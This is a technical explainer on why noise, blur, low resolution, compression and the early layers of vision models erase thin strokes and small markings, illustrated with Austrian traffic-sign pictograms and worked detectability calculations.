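# Why noise, blur and low resolution hide thin strokes and small marks from vision models

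## What fine markings are and how they get lost

The Austrian warning sign for a pedestrian crossing shows a person walking over a zebra crossing, which the design in use in 2021 draws with small, thin patches of ink. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) trained image classifiers on degraded pictures of the sign. They found that the patches soon became imperceptible and that the models seemed to rely on the person instead.

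Those patches are an example of a fine marking, which is a thin stroke or small patch, a few pixels wide or less, that carries part of an image's meaning. Other examples are the gap that separates a 3 from an 8 and the comma in "2,4t" on an Austrian axle-weight sign, without which the limit becomes 24 tonnes. Such marks tend to disappear first when a picture is noisy, blurred or low in resolution. This matters on the road because warning signs indicate a hazard ahead, and Jusline's *§ 49 StVO 1960*, part of the Austrian road code, requires drivers to respond, by slowing down if necessary. A driver-assistance system that reads signs through a camera has to get the same information from the same markings.

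### Images, lines and models

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel records how much light fell on one small patch of the camera's sensor, using one number in a grey image and three in a colour image. If 0 is black and 1 is white, contrast is the difference in brightness between a marking and its surroundings, so a dark line at 0.1 on a pale background at 0.9 has a contrast of 0.8.

Stroke width is the width of a line in pixels, so it depends on both the sign and the picture. If a line takes up one fiftieth of a sign's width, it is two pixels wide when the sign spans 100 pixels. It is about 1.3 pixels wide when the sign spans 64 pixels, the full width of the pictures Maletzky and colleagues used, and less than half a pixel wide on a distant sign that spans 20.

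A classifier picks one label for a whole image from a fixed list, such as the 24 sign classes in the Austrian study. A detector searches a larger scene and draws a labelled box around each object it finds. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. All three pass the image through a stack of layers. The early layers respond to small local patterns such as edges, and the later ones combine those patterns into objects. Many current models first divide the image into units called tokens, which often correspond to small squares of pixels.

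### What each corruption does to a thin dark line

Corruptions are changes to an image, such as noise, blur and bad weather, that are not meant to fool a model. The term excludes adversarial changes, which an attacker computes to mislead a classifier. The easiest way to see how corruptions differ is to look at what each one does to a thin black line on white paper.

**Sensor noise.** A camera turns photons into electrons, electrons into a voltage and the voltage into a number. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) traces a separate kind of noise to each step. Even a perfect sensor would have shot noise in the first step, because light arrives in discrete photons. A pixel that should collect 100 electrons may collect 93 in one exposure and 108 in the next. The typical error is the square root of the count, which is 10% at 100 electrons and 1% at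 10,000. The absolute error still grows with the light, so shot noise speckles white paper more than a black line on it. Read noise comes from the electronics and is equally strong in bright and dark areas, so it roughens the line as well. The final step rounds each voltage to the nearest available number, and a line fainter than one rounding step can disappear.

Two other kinds of noise are particularly harmful to thin strokes. Impulse noise sets isolated pixels to extreme values. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) attributes it to bit errors. One white pixel cuts a one-pixel line in two but barely changes a line five pixels wide. Banding comes from uneven readout of the sensor. According to *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026), it appears as horizontal or vertical stripes, so the camera can add false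 thin lines to a picture as well as hide real ones.

An unfocused lens blurs an image by spreading each point of light over a small disc, which makes a thin dark line wider and fainter. If the lens spreads a one-pixel line evenly over five pixels, the result is a band five pixels wide with a fifth of the contrast. Under the same blur, a line 20 pixels wide keeps its full contrast in the middle and softens only at the edges. Neighbouring stripes can also merge, because their blurred bands overlap and the white between them turns grey. A zebra crossing can become a single smudge at a level of blur that would leave one stripe on its own quite visible.

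Motion blur spreads light along the path of relative movement while the shutter is open. A line parallel to that path survives nearly intact except at its ends, while a line across it fades. Camera software also smooths images. Becker, Weiss and colleagues point out in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) that these blurs look alike but depend on different things: defocus on aperture and depth, motion blur on movement and shutter timing, and software smoothing on the processing settings. A detector that handles a benchmark's artificial blur may therefore still fail on real blur.

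Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that defocus raised a handwritten-digit classifier's error rate far more than random (Gaussian) noise did. They attributed this to strokes spreading over a wider area and losing their edges. However, they tested much stronger blur than noise. Their blur discs reached 8 pixels across on images 28 pixels wide, while their noise had a standard deviation of at most 4 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The experiment is therefore good evidence that defocus destroys strokes, but almost no evidence that strokes withstand noise.

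A sign covers fewer pixels when the camera is farther away or when software downsamples (shrinks) the picture. Each pixel then holds roughly the average brightness of the area it covers. A black line a quarter of a pixel wide darkens its pixel by only a quarter of the line's contrast, and if it straddles two pixels evenly, each darkens by half that amount. A gap narrower than a pixel fills with grey, so a 3 with narrow openings on its left side starts to look like an 8.

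An object that covers too few pixels can look blurred, but the cause is different and refocusing doesn't help. In one of the household videos behind *Hawkeye* (2026), a project on reading illegible text, the print on a book shrank from 19 pixels tall to 6 within a single clip, and the paper attributes the lost letter detail to scale rather than defocus. Resizing an image can have the same effect. In an example from *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), a car 20 pixels wide in a large drone photo is about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude, Anthropic's vision-language model. An image's pixel count doesn't guarantee detail either. To simulate distance, Maletzky and colleagues shrank their sign pictures and then enlarged them to the original 64 by 64 pixels, which restored the pixel count but not the stripes.

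JPEG, the usual format for photographs, compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rounding the fine detail in each block more heavily than the coarse pattern. Although a strong black line survives with faint ripples beside it, the rounding can erase a pale, thin line by flattening its whole block to an even tone.

**Weather and light.** Fog lets through only a fraction of the scene's light and adds grey light of its own. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) applies this standard haze model to drone photographs for search and rescue. If a quarter of the light gets through, a contrast of 0.8 falls to 0.2 for thick and thin lines alike. Thin lines still disappear first, because sensor noise hides a faint mark more easily when the mark covers few pixels.

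In the same work, rain consists of bright streaks over a blurred and darkened veil. A streak that crosses the line leaves a gap in it, and because the streaks are also thin lines, they make the marking harder to pick out. The strongest low-light setting in *AegisBench* keeps 4.5% of the light, which makes the sensor's shot noise nearly five times larger relative to the signal. Too much light causes a problem particular to road signs. Maletzky and colleagues describe how bright areas of reflective sign foil seem to grow over their darker neighbours, which would narrow a thin black stroke from both sides. They left the effect for later experiments.

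**Benchmarks and severity.** To compare models, researchers use software to corrupt images at graded strengths and count the models' errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich set the pattern in 2019 with ImageNet-C, which corrupts the validation photos of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It applies 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG), each at five severity steps. The steps run from barely noticeable to ruinous, but the same step can mean different amounts of distortion in different corruptions or benchmarks. When Becker and colleagues measured the average pixel distortion at each step, ImageNet-C's weakest Gaussian noise had an error of roughly 8% of the brightness range (converted from their decibel figure), nearly five times that of the strongest noise Zhou and colleagues had used. For colour saturation, step 3 distorted the pixels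 less than step 2. These averages also don't show what happens to fine markings. Pixelation at step 3 ranked as the second mildest of 19 corruptions by this measure, although it removes thin lines most directly. Thin lines occupy so few pixels that losing them hardly changes the average. In the Austrian sign study, only the amount of downsampling rises across the five levels.

### Three places where a marking can disappear

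All the damage described so far happens before the picture reaches the model, except for the resizing inside a service such as Claude. A marking can also be clear in the photograph and still not affect the answer. It helps to ask at which stage the marking was lost.

| Where the marking disappears | What happens | How to test for it | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the image | The recorded pixels no longer distinguish the marking from its background | Calculate how well an ideal observer, one that uses all the information in the image, could do | A thicker stroke, more light, a better lens, a closer camera |
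| Between the image and the later layers | Resizing, division into tokens or the first layers average the marking away | Crop and enlarge the region, then see whether the answer improves | Larger input, cropping, a network that keeps fine detail for longer |
| In training | The model learns to do without the marking, because other cues suffice | Remove the marking from clear images and see whether the output changes | Training images in which the marking decides the answer |

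The right fix depends on how the marking was lost. A sharper camera does not help a classifier that has learned to use only the walking person. Retraining cannot bring back stripes that the sensor never recorded, and a model trained hard on such pictures will learn to rely on whatever else is in them. A result from Zhou and colleagues suggests that some damage in the middle category may be repairable. In a small network with five trainable layers, adjusting only the first three on distorted pictures worked about as well as adjusting all five. However, they measured overall accuracy on small photographs, so the result does not show whether thin strokes can be recovered this way.

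If corruption wipes out the stripes in a large share of the training images, the model may also learn to rely on them less in the images where they survive. Maletzky and colleagues propose roughly this explanation for the Austrian sign, saying that the patches quickly become imperceptible under corruption, "and hence the models do not pay attention to them".

Calling the stripes "imperceptible" can mean two things. It may mean that no observer, human or machine, could find them in those pixels. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image models, excludes severity 5 of ImageNet-C for a similar reason, because the damage often hid the object itself. A wrong answer on such a picture is not evidence of a weakness in the model. "Imperceptible" may also mean that the stripes are present in the pixels but this particular model doesn't use them, which is a fact about the model and its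 training.

The Austrian study provides no way to tell these apart. Its pictures ranged from lightly to heavily downsampled, so the stripes were probably visible in some and gone from others. The researchers did not compare the results with human readers or make claims about what people could see. Their evidence of neglect comes from attribution maps, which show the pixels a method credits for a model's output, and they warn against reading too much into these maps.

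A person can partly settle whether a marking has been lost by looking at the image at the size the network receives. Someone who opens the original drone picture from Vohra and Xu sees 20 pixels of car, while the model receives 6.

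## Calculating whether a marking survives in the image

Whether a marking survives in the image depends on its size on the sensor, how far blur spreads it, how resizing and compression change it, and how strong the noise is relative to it. Most of these steps have a simple formula. The running example is a warning sign 60 cm wide with a black stroke 10 mm wide, seen by a camera whose picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees.

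### From the sign to the pixels

An ordinary lens projects the scene much as a pinhole does, so an object's size in the picture shrinks in proportion to its distance:

size in pixels = focal length in pixels × real size / distance

The focal length in pixels describes the lens and the sensor together. It equals half the picture's width in pixels divided by the tangent of half the angle of view. For this camera that is 960 / tan 30°, or about 1,663. At 50 m the sign therefore spans 1,663 × 0.6 / 50 = 20 pixels, and the stroke is 0.33 pixels wide. The stroke reaches a full pixel only at about 17 m, where the sign spans 60 pixels. A detector may find the sign easily at a distance where its strokes are a fraction of a pixel wide.

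Doubling the number of pixels across the same angle doubles the size of everything in the image, measured in pixels. Narrowing the view to 30 degrees has roughly the same effect, raising the focal length to about 3,580 pixels, but it cuts off more of the roadside. The formula uses the distance along the camera's axis and applies only to a sign that faces the camera. A sign turned 45 degrees about its post appears 29% narrower but no shorter, so its vertical strokes get thinner while its horizontal ones only get shorter. Fisheye lenses need a different formula.

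### Blur

The usual model of mild blur spreads each point of light into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spot, and the standard deviation s gives the spot's size in pixels. The middle of a blurred line is then a weighted average of the line and the paper around it. The line's share of that average is the part of the bell curve that lies within half a line width of the centre. For a long line of width w, the share of the contrast that remains at the centre is

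erf(w / (2√2 s))

where erf is the error function, available in any spreadsheet. A small square patch loses light on all four sides, so it keeps the square of this share. The table gives the results for s = 1. Its last column shows how much difference remains between the middle of a stripe and the middle of a gap, when stripes and gaps are equally wide.

| Width in pixels | Single long line | Square patch | Repeated stripes |
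|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 15% | 1% |
| 2 | 68% | 47% | 37% |
| 4 | 95% | 91% | 91% |

Benchmark blurs are often much stronger than an s of 1. The library yamle contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, in which the Gaussian blur for pictures wider than 64 pixels has an s of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6, depending on severity. A one-pixel line keeps 38% of its contrast when s is 1 and 7% when s is 6, while a four-pixel line keeps 95% and 26%. The defocus blur in the same code spreads each point over a disc. Even at severity 1, the disc has a radius of three pixels and covers 29 pixels. Seven of those are in its middle column, so an upright one-pixel line keeps 7/29 of its contrast, or 24%. At severity 5 it keeps less than 7%.

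A marking with low contrast at its centre may still be recoverable. Blur spreads a line's darkness into the neighbouring pixels without destroying it, so a computer could recover the original line from a picture with no noise or rounding. Blur is so damaging when it is combined with noise.

### Downsampling and compression

When software shrinks a picture by a factor of k, each new pixel replaces a k-by-k block of old ones. If the software averages each block, a stroke of width w, narrower than k, keeps at most w/k of its contrast, and less if it straddles two blocks.

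ImageNet-C's pixelation averages blocks of pixels. In yamle's version for larger pictures, it shrinks the image to 60% of its width at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5, then enlarges it again. A one-pixel line keeps at most 60% of its contrast at severity 1 and at most 25% at severity 5.

Software can also shrink a picture by keeping only every k-th pixel. The stroke then survives at full contrast or vanishes, depending on where it lies. With k = 4, a line one pixel wide has a one-in-four chance of surviving, and moving the camera slightly can change the outcome. Regular patterns may turn into different ones. If a pattern has a dark stripe every three pixels and the software keeps every fourth pixel, one in three of the remaining pixels is dark. The small picture still has stripes, but they correspond to stripes 12 pixels apart in the original rather than three. If the original stripes are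 four pixels apart, the pattern becomes solid black or solid white.

JPEG compression is harder to put into one formula. It represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a whole number of steps. The brightness table that most software uses at quality 50 has step sizes from 10 to 121, with the larger steps mostly on the finer patterns. Lower quality settings make the steps larger. Any pattern weaker than half its step size rounds to zero.

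The yamle JPEG settings for larger pictures run from quality 25 at severity 1 to quality 7 at severity 5. At quality 7, every pattern that makes up a vertical one-pixel line rounds to zero if the line's contrast is below about 0.11, or 0.16 in the least favourable position within the block. The calculated limits at quality 25 are about 0.03 and 0.05. Below these limits, the block keeps at most a slight change in its overall tone. A line with a contrast of 0.5 survives both settings, although quality 7 distorts it. Many encoders also store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which makes a thin coloured line even harder to preserve on a background of similar brightness.

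### Noise and detectability

Noise works differently from blur and averaging. If it is equally likely to brighten or darken a pixel, it leaves a marking's average contrast alone. What changes is how confidently anyone can tell the marking from a chance fluctuation. Detectability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures this:

d′ = contrast × √(area in pixels) / noise

Noise here means the standard deviation of the random error in one pixel, on the same 0 to 1 scale as contrast. The square root appears because random errors partly cancel when pixels are added together. For example, a stroke of 1 by 8 pixels with a contrast of 0.5 is darker than the paper by a total of 8 × 0.5 = 4. If the noise is 0.38, the error in that total is 0.38 × √8, or 1.07, which gives a d′ of 4 / 1.07, or 3.7. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels with the same contrast and noise has a total signal of 200 and an error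 of 7.6. Its d′ is 26, which makes it seven times as detectable as the stroke.

If half the pictures contain the marking and the cut-off lies midway between the two average totals, 31% of the answers are wrong at a d′ of 1. The error rate falls to 16% at a d′ of 2, 3% at 3.7, and practically zero at 26.

The noise of 0.38 matches the strongest Gaussian noise in yamle's version of ImageNet-C for larger pictures. The weaker steps are 0.08, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.26, so the stroke's d′ falls from 17.7 at severity 1 to 3.7 at severity 5. The code draws the noise separately for red, green and blue, so averaging the three channels of a grey marking reduces the noise to 0.22 and raises the stroke's d′ to 6.4. The code also cuts off values below 0 and above 1. If the stroke is at 0.25 and the paper at 0.75, this lowers the average contrast from 0.5 to 0.39, but it reduces the noise by a similar proportion,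 so detectability changes little here.

Smaller pictures get weaker noise. The strongest step is 0.18 for pictures 64 pixels wide, the size in the Austrian sign study, and 0.10 for pictures 32 pixels wide or less. A severity number therefore means little without the picture size. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of their ImageNet-C paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported that results on corrupted 32-by-32-pixel pictures did not predict robustness on larger ones.

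### The ideal observer

The d′ formula describes the ideal observer, which no person or network can outperform on the same pixels. This observer knows exactly what the marking looks like, where it would be and how the noise behaves. It calculates how probable the recorded pixels would be with and without the marking, then picks the case in which they are more probable. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, this amounts to multiplying each pixel by the change the marking should cause there, adding up the results and comparing the total with a cut-off.

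Vision scientists use the method on the human eye. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* describes it as a way to separate the effects of what the eye's first measurements preserve from inefficiencies in the later decision. The method can also show whether an "imperceptible" marking is missing from a camera's pixels or is present but unused by the classifier.

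The calculation compares two specified pictures and uses only the pixels where they differ. Suppose a digit has 100 pixels of ink at a contrast of 0.5, and the gaps that separate a 3 from an 8 cover 12 pixels. In noise of 0.38, d′ is 13 for detecting a digit and 4.6 for telling a 3 from an 8, so an observer can be sure that a digit is there and still sometimes misidentify it.

Reith and Wandell (2019), in *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity*, tested how close trained networks come to this limit. They simulated a small camera that recorded about 300 photons per pixel, with only shot noise. For each pattern and contrast, they trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, to tell pictures with the pattern from pictures without it. They compared the contrast that the network and the ideal observer each needed to reach a d′ of 1.5. Contrast sensitivity is the inverse of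 that contrast, so a higher value means a fainter pattern can be detected at that level.

The network's sensitivity was 3% below the ideal observer's on average for regular wave patterns, and 6% below for faces. Its sensitivity to discs also followed the ideal observer's closely, growing roughly with the square root of the disc's area, as the formula predicts. The smallest discs departed from this rule because the lens blurred them, and the largest because they nearly filled the sensor.

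The network did much worse on fine, irregular textures. When Reith and Wandell shuffled the pixels of a wave pattern, the network lost about 70% of its sensitivity and did worse than a much simpler linear classifier. The ideal observer did as well as before, because its sum does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. Reith and Wandell suggest the network's design suits patterns that repeat across the image, because its first layer applies the same small filters everywhere. Two older networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, also had only about half the ideal observer's sensitivity to faces.

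The experiment's patterns did not include thin strokes, and the near-ideal results came under unusually favourable conditions. Each network was trained on 300,000 examples of a single task, and sensitivity kept improving until somewhere between 100,000 and 300,000 examples. The experiment is good evidence that a network can come close to the ideal observer on simple shapes, but a sign classifier that learned 24 classes from far more varied pictures may perform much worse than the ideal observer.

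With shot noise, a faint marking's d′ is roughly its fractional change in brightness times the square root of the total number of photons in its area. A stroke covering eight pixels at 300 photons each collects 2,400 photons, so it reaches a d′ of 1.5 when it differs from its background by about 3%. The 400-pixel patch needs a difference of only 0.4% to reach the same d′. A longer exposure or an average over several frames raises d′ by adding photons.

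### Why the order of corruptions matters

Blur before noise makes a thin stroke much harder to detect than the same blur after noise. If a lens with s = 1 blurs the 1 by 8 pixel stroke before the sensor adds noise of 0.38, the ideal observer's d′ falls from 3.7 to about 1.8, because the stroke's darkness is spread over more pixels, each with its own noise. An observer that used only the eight original pixels would have a d′ of about 1.3. The 20 by 20 patch is hardly affected, because most of its area is far from an edge.

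If software applies the same blur after the noise is added, it smooths the stroke and the noise together. The picture looks cleaner because the noise in each pixel falls from 0.38 to about 0.11, but the stroke also fades. An ideal observer can allow for the blur, so its d′ stays at 3.7 as long as the software doesn't round the pixel values too coarsely afterwards.

The effect is even stronger with downsampling. The table uses averaging by a factor of 4 and assumes the stroke and patch line up with the blocks.

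| What happens to the picture | d′ of the 1 × 8 stroke | d′ of the 20 × 20 patch |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 3.7 | 26 |
| Blur, then noise | 1.8 | 25 |
| Noise, then blur | 3.7 | 26 |
| Downsampling, then noise | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| Noise, then downsampling | 1.9 | 26 |

Averaging after the noise is added reduces the noise in each pixel to a quarter. The patch keeps its full d′ because the lower noise makes up for having fewer pixels. The stroke loses half its d′ because every block that contains a piece of it also contains three rows of blank paper, which add noise but no signal.

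In a camera, distance and lens blur affect the image before the sensor adds noise, while software resizing happens afterwards. Enlarging or shrinking a finished photograph therefore does not reproduce a change of distance. Similarly, adding noise to a sharp picture and then blurring it does not reproduce the image from an unfocused camera at night. The stroke in that test picture is twice as detectable as it would be through the real lens.

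Distance also reduces d′ more for thin strokes than for large patches. Doubling the distance to a patch that spans several pixels halves its height and width in the image, so its d′ halves. A stroke already thinner than a pixel loses half its contrast and half its length in pixels, so its d′ falls by a factor of about 2.8. For a dot smaller than a pixel, d′ falls by a factor of four.

We can combine all of this in one calculation for the road sign. Suppose the 10 mm stroke is 20 cm long and has a contrast of 0.8, and the lens blurs the image with an s of 0.7 pixels. A noise level of 0.02 corresponds to about 2,500 electrons in a white pixel, and a noise level of 0.1 corresponds to 100.

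| Distance | Sign width in pixels | Stroke width in pixels | d′ at noise 0.02 | d′ at noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 40 | 0.67 | 56 | 11 |
| 50 m | 20 | 0.33 | 19 | 3.9 |
| 100 m | 10 | 0.17 | 6.4 | 1.3 |

In good light, the ideal observer can still easily detect a stroke a third of a pixel wide, which the camera records as a faint grey line. In poor light, the same stroke is marginal at 50 m and mostly lost at 100 m. These are upper limits on detection, because a real system isn't given the exact background and has to handle dirt, shadows and uneven light.

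Detecting a stroke is also easier than separating it from its neighbours. A camera needs at least two pixels per repeat to resolve a repeating pattern. Stripes 10 mm wide with 10 mm gaps repeat every 20 mm, so this camera can resolve them only within about 17 m. At 50 m they form an almost even grey area. The ideal observer could confidently distinguish that area from white paper, but it would have almost no information to distinguish a zebra crossing from a plain grey bar.

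### The cost of not knowing where to look

So far the observer has known where the marking would be. If it has to search, it can also mistake a chance fluctuation for the marking, and the risk grows with the number of places it searches. Among M independent places that contain only noise, the strongest response is typically close to √(2 ln M) times the noise in a single response. This factor is about 2.4 for 16 places, 4.3 for 10,000 and 5.3 for a million.

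With a cut-off of 4.3 and 10,000 places, about 9% of blank pictures give a false alarm. A marking with a d′ of exactly 4.3 passes the cut-off only half the time, and a marking needs a d′ of about 5.6 to pass 90% of the time. The stroke from the earlier example has a d′ of 3.7. An observer who knows where to look answers correctly 97% of the time, but when the stroke could be in any of 10,000 places, it passes the cut-off in only 28% of pictures.

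Reith and Wandell measured how uncertainty about position affects sensitivity, using a patch of waves that could appear in one place or in any of 16. The ideal observer and ResNet-18 both became about half as sensitive with 16 places, so the network handled the uncertainty as well as any method could. The linear classifier fell to about a quarter of its original sensitivity.

The penalty grows slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 10,000 places to 20,000 raises the cut-off only from 4.29 to 4.45. The penalty becomes serious when the observer doesn't know the marking's shape either, because the number of possible shapes can be enormous.

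### Faint lines of unknown shape

Ofir, Galun and colleagues (2017), in *On Detection of Faint Edges in Noisy Images*, treat edge detection as a search through a set of candidate curves. For each candidate, they average the pixels in a narrow strip on either side and take half the difference between the two averages. This matched filter follows the shape of the curve, so it averages away noise along the edge without blurring across it. If the strips together are w pixels wide and L pixels long, the noise in the response is σ/√(wL), where σ is the noise in one pixel.

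To keep false alarms rare, the response has to exceed the strongest one that noise alone is likely to produce among all K candidates. Ofir and colleagues derive the approximate threshold

T = σ √(2 ln(K/δ) / (wL))

where δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm in a blank picture. It is the search penalty from before, multiplied by the noise in one averaged response. A longer edge has two opposing effects on it. The averages become more reliable, which lowers the threshold, but there may be more candidates to rule out.

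For straight lines, averaging over a greater length lowers the detection threshold. The method checks about eight candidates per pixel at every length, so the threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the length. In a picture of 257 by 257 pixels with w = 4 and δ = 0.5, the formula gives a threshold of 0.93σ for lines 8 pixels long, 0.47σ for 32 pixels and 0.23σ for 128. The brightness step across the edge has to be twice the threshold, because the response is half the difference in brightness. In principle, a straight edge can be detected however faint it is, if it is long enough.

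Curves of unknown shape behave differently, because a curve can turn at every step and the number of possible curves grows exponentially with length L. In the set that Ofir and colleagues search, it grows roughly as 2 to the power of 0.65L. The logarithm of this number therefore grows in proportion to L, which cancels the benefit of averaging over L pixels. With w = 4, the threshold levels off at about half the noise level as curves get longer. When they ran their method on pure noise, the strongest responses levelled off at about the same value.

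The formula treats the candidates as independent, although many of them overlap. Ofir and colleagues also prove directly that the floor doesn't depend on this simplification. They trace a path through pure noise, starting at any pixel and moving one column to the right at a time, to whichever of two neighbouring pixels gives the stronger response. For a filter with w = 2, the path's average response is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, however long the path is. Every noisy picture contains such a path, so a real curve with a weaker average response can't be told from noise by that average alone.

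*Fast Detection of Curved Edges at Low SNR* (Ofir, Galun and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by the same group, compared edge detectors on a drawing of straight lines, circles and a letter S with added noise. Each method was scored from 0 to 1 on how many edges it found and how many of its edges were real. When the brightness steps were 0.6 to 1 times the noise, the group's curve search scored 0.47, and the Canny detector, a standard method that looks for local changes in brightness, scored 0.24. Removing noise with a well-regarded program before running Canny lowered its score to 0.12, which fits the group's argument that such programs work on small patches and tend to smooth faint edges away. Three methods designed for ordinary photographs scored between 0.18 and 0.30. All the methods improved as the noise fell, and at steps of 2.2 to 2.6 times the noise, Canny scored 0.85 and the curve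 search 0.88.

Thin lines follow similar rules to edges. In *Fast and Asymptotically Powerful Detection for Filamentary Objects in Digital Images*, Ni, Cao and Huo (2020) hid a winding chain one pixel thick in a noisy strip of 10 by 60 pixels. Their method first marks every pixel above a cut-off and looks for unusually long runs of marked neighbours. If no run is long enough, it checks whether any run is unusually bright on average. In most of their tests, the faintest chain the method could detect was one to two times as bright as the noise. They say people can hardly see such a chain when it is less than three times as bright as the noise, but they base this on their own sample pictures and report no experiment with viewers.

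Their figure agrees with the search penalty. If the chain can move by at most one row at each step, a strip of that size has roughly 10 × 3⁵⁹ possible chains. The penalty for that many candidates is about 11.6, which averaging over 60 pixels reduces to 1.5 times the noise per pixel. An observer that already knew the chain's path would have a d′ of 7.7 for a chain only as bright as the noise.

The floor applies to methods that look for the single best curve. Detecting a line without tracing it is slightly easier. *Searching for a trail of evidence in a maze* (Arias-Castro and colleagues, 2008) considers a path of m pixels with a known starting point, in noise with a standard deviation of 1. Reliable detection is possible if the path's extra brightness is well above 1/√(log m), and impossible for any method if it is well below 1/log m. *Thresholds For Detecting An Anomalous Path From Noisy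 Environments* (Chatterjee and Zeitouni, 2017) showed that the result still holds when the starting point is unknown. The threshold 1/√(log m) falls toward zero as the path gets longer, but only from 0.38 at 1,000 pixels to 0.27 at a million, so the change makes little difference at the size of a photograph.

Cracks in a road surface or nerve fibres under a microscope come close to this hardest case. Road sign markings are easier because their shapes come from a published catalogue. Once a detector has found the sign's outline, the position, size and tilt of each stroke are known to within a few pixels, which reduces the candidates from an enormous number to perhaps a few hundred. The cut-off for 300 candidates is about 3.4.

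## How resizing and the network's first layers lose a marking

A thin stroke that an ideal observer could detect in the camera image can still fade or vanish at each step inside the recognition system. Software first resizes the image to a size the model accepts. The model's first layers then filter it and discard some of the results, or divide it into tokens.

### Resizing to the model's input

At 17 m, the 10 mm stroke from the running example is one pixel wide in a picture 1,920 pixels across, and the sign is 60 pixels wide. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model tested in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025), accepts pictures of 336 by 336 pixels. Shrinking the whole frame to that width by averaging leaves the stroke with at most 18% of its contrast and the sign about 10 pixels wide. A system that first crops the sign from the full frame, then resizes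 only the crop to 64 pixels, loses almost nothing.

Current services accept larger pictures. Vohra and Xu collected the services' size rules and checked them against the token counts the services reported. Newer Claude models receive at most 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. OpenAI's default keeps pictures at full size but rejects any that need more than 30,000 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. The host of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, shrinks pictures that need more than 16,384 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is within all three limits and is not resized. Claude's older standard setting, which has a limit of 1,568 tokens, would shrink it to about three quarters of its width.

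The resizing software matters too. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) compared the resizing functions of common image libraries and found that one of them, Pillow, smooths images consistently before shrinking them. This smoothing avoids the all-or-nothing losses described earlier.

### Filters, striding and aliasing

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. To save computation, many networks move the filters two pixels at a time (a stride of two). As *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) explains, this is equivalent to filtering at every position and then discarding every second result in each direction, which leaves a quarter of the results.

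Discarding results can cause aliasing, in which a fine pattern becomes indistinguishable from a coarser one. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, point out that standard networks have no explicit mechanism to prevent it. The remedy from signal processing is to smooth the results before discarding any.

In this example, a row of pixels is blank except for a one-pixel stroke with a contrast of 1. A stride of two keeps every second pixel. The smoothing filter used here replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, which turns the stroke into 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. The table shows the values that remain around the stroke.

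| | Stroke on a pixel that the stride keeps | Stroke on a pixel that the stride skips |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Smoothing first | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

With smoothing, the stroke always leaves a trace, though a fainter one. If the row already contained noise, an ideal observer would keep 84% of the stroke's original d′ in the first position and 54% in the second. Without smoothing, it would keep 100% in the first position and none in the second.

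Smoothing cannot preserve stripes too fine for the new grid. It turns one-pixel black and white stripes into an even grey, which is less misleading than solid black or white but still loses the stripes.

Pooling layers can fill gaps in a similar way. Max-pooling keeps the largest filter response in each small window. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) splits this into taking the maximum at every position and then discarding some of the results. Suppose a filter responds to stripes with 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the picture moves by one pixel, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the gaps are gone. The paper proposes a blur between the two steps. With the blur filter from the previous example, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the move and a constant 0.75 after it. The change is smaller, but the stripes still vanish in one of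 the two positions.

Many networks also set negative responses to zero, which can erase a stroke. A filter with weights −0.5, 1, −0.5 responds to the one-pixel stroke with 1 at its centre and −0.5 on either side. If the stride keeps only the side responses, setting them to zero removes the stroke from that filter's output. Zeroing negative responses can also create sharp edges after a blur, so smoothing does not guarantee stable results. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that shifting a picture by one pixel could drastically change a network's output, and that adding smoothing brought no significant improvement.

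A network has many filters, so a stroke missing from one filter's output may appear in another's. Ribeiro and Schön found that this redundancy is important for telling fine wave patterns apart. They also found aliasing in the middle layers of an image classifier, although it could in principle have learned its own smoothing filters. ResNet-18 uses a stride of two in both its first filters and its first pooling layer, yet it came close to the ideal observer on Reith and Wandell's wave patterns. Striding therefore doesn't have to lose a faint pattern of that kind if a network gets enough training on it.

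### Division into tokens

Vision transformers, the image encoders in most current vision-language models, divide the picture into squares, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each square into a list of numbers called a token. Some models then merge neighbouring tokens, so that each one covers a larger square. A stroke of 1 by 8 pixels covers 4% of a 14-pixel square and 1% of a 28-pixel square. A token can still represent the stroke, because it is not a simple average of the pixels, but only if the encoder has learned to record such detail.

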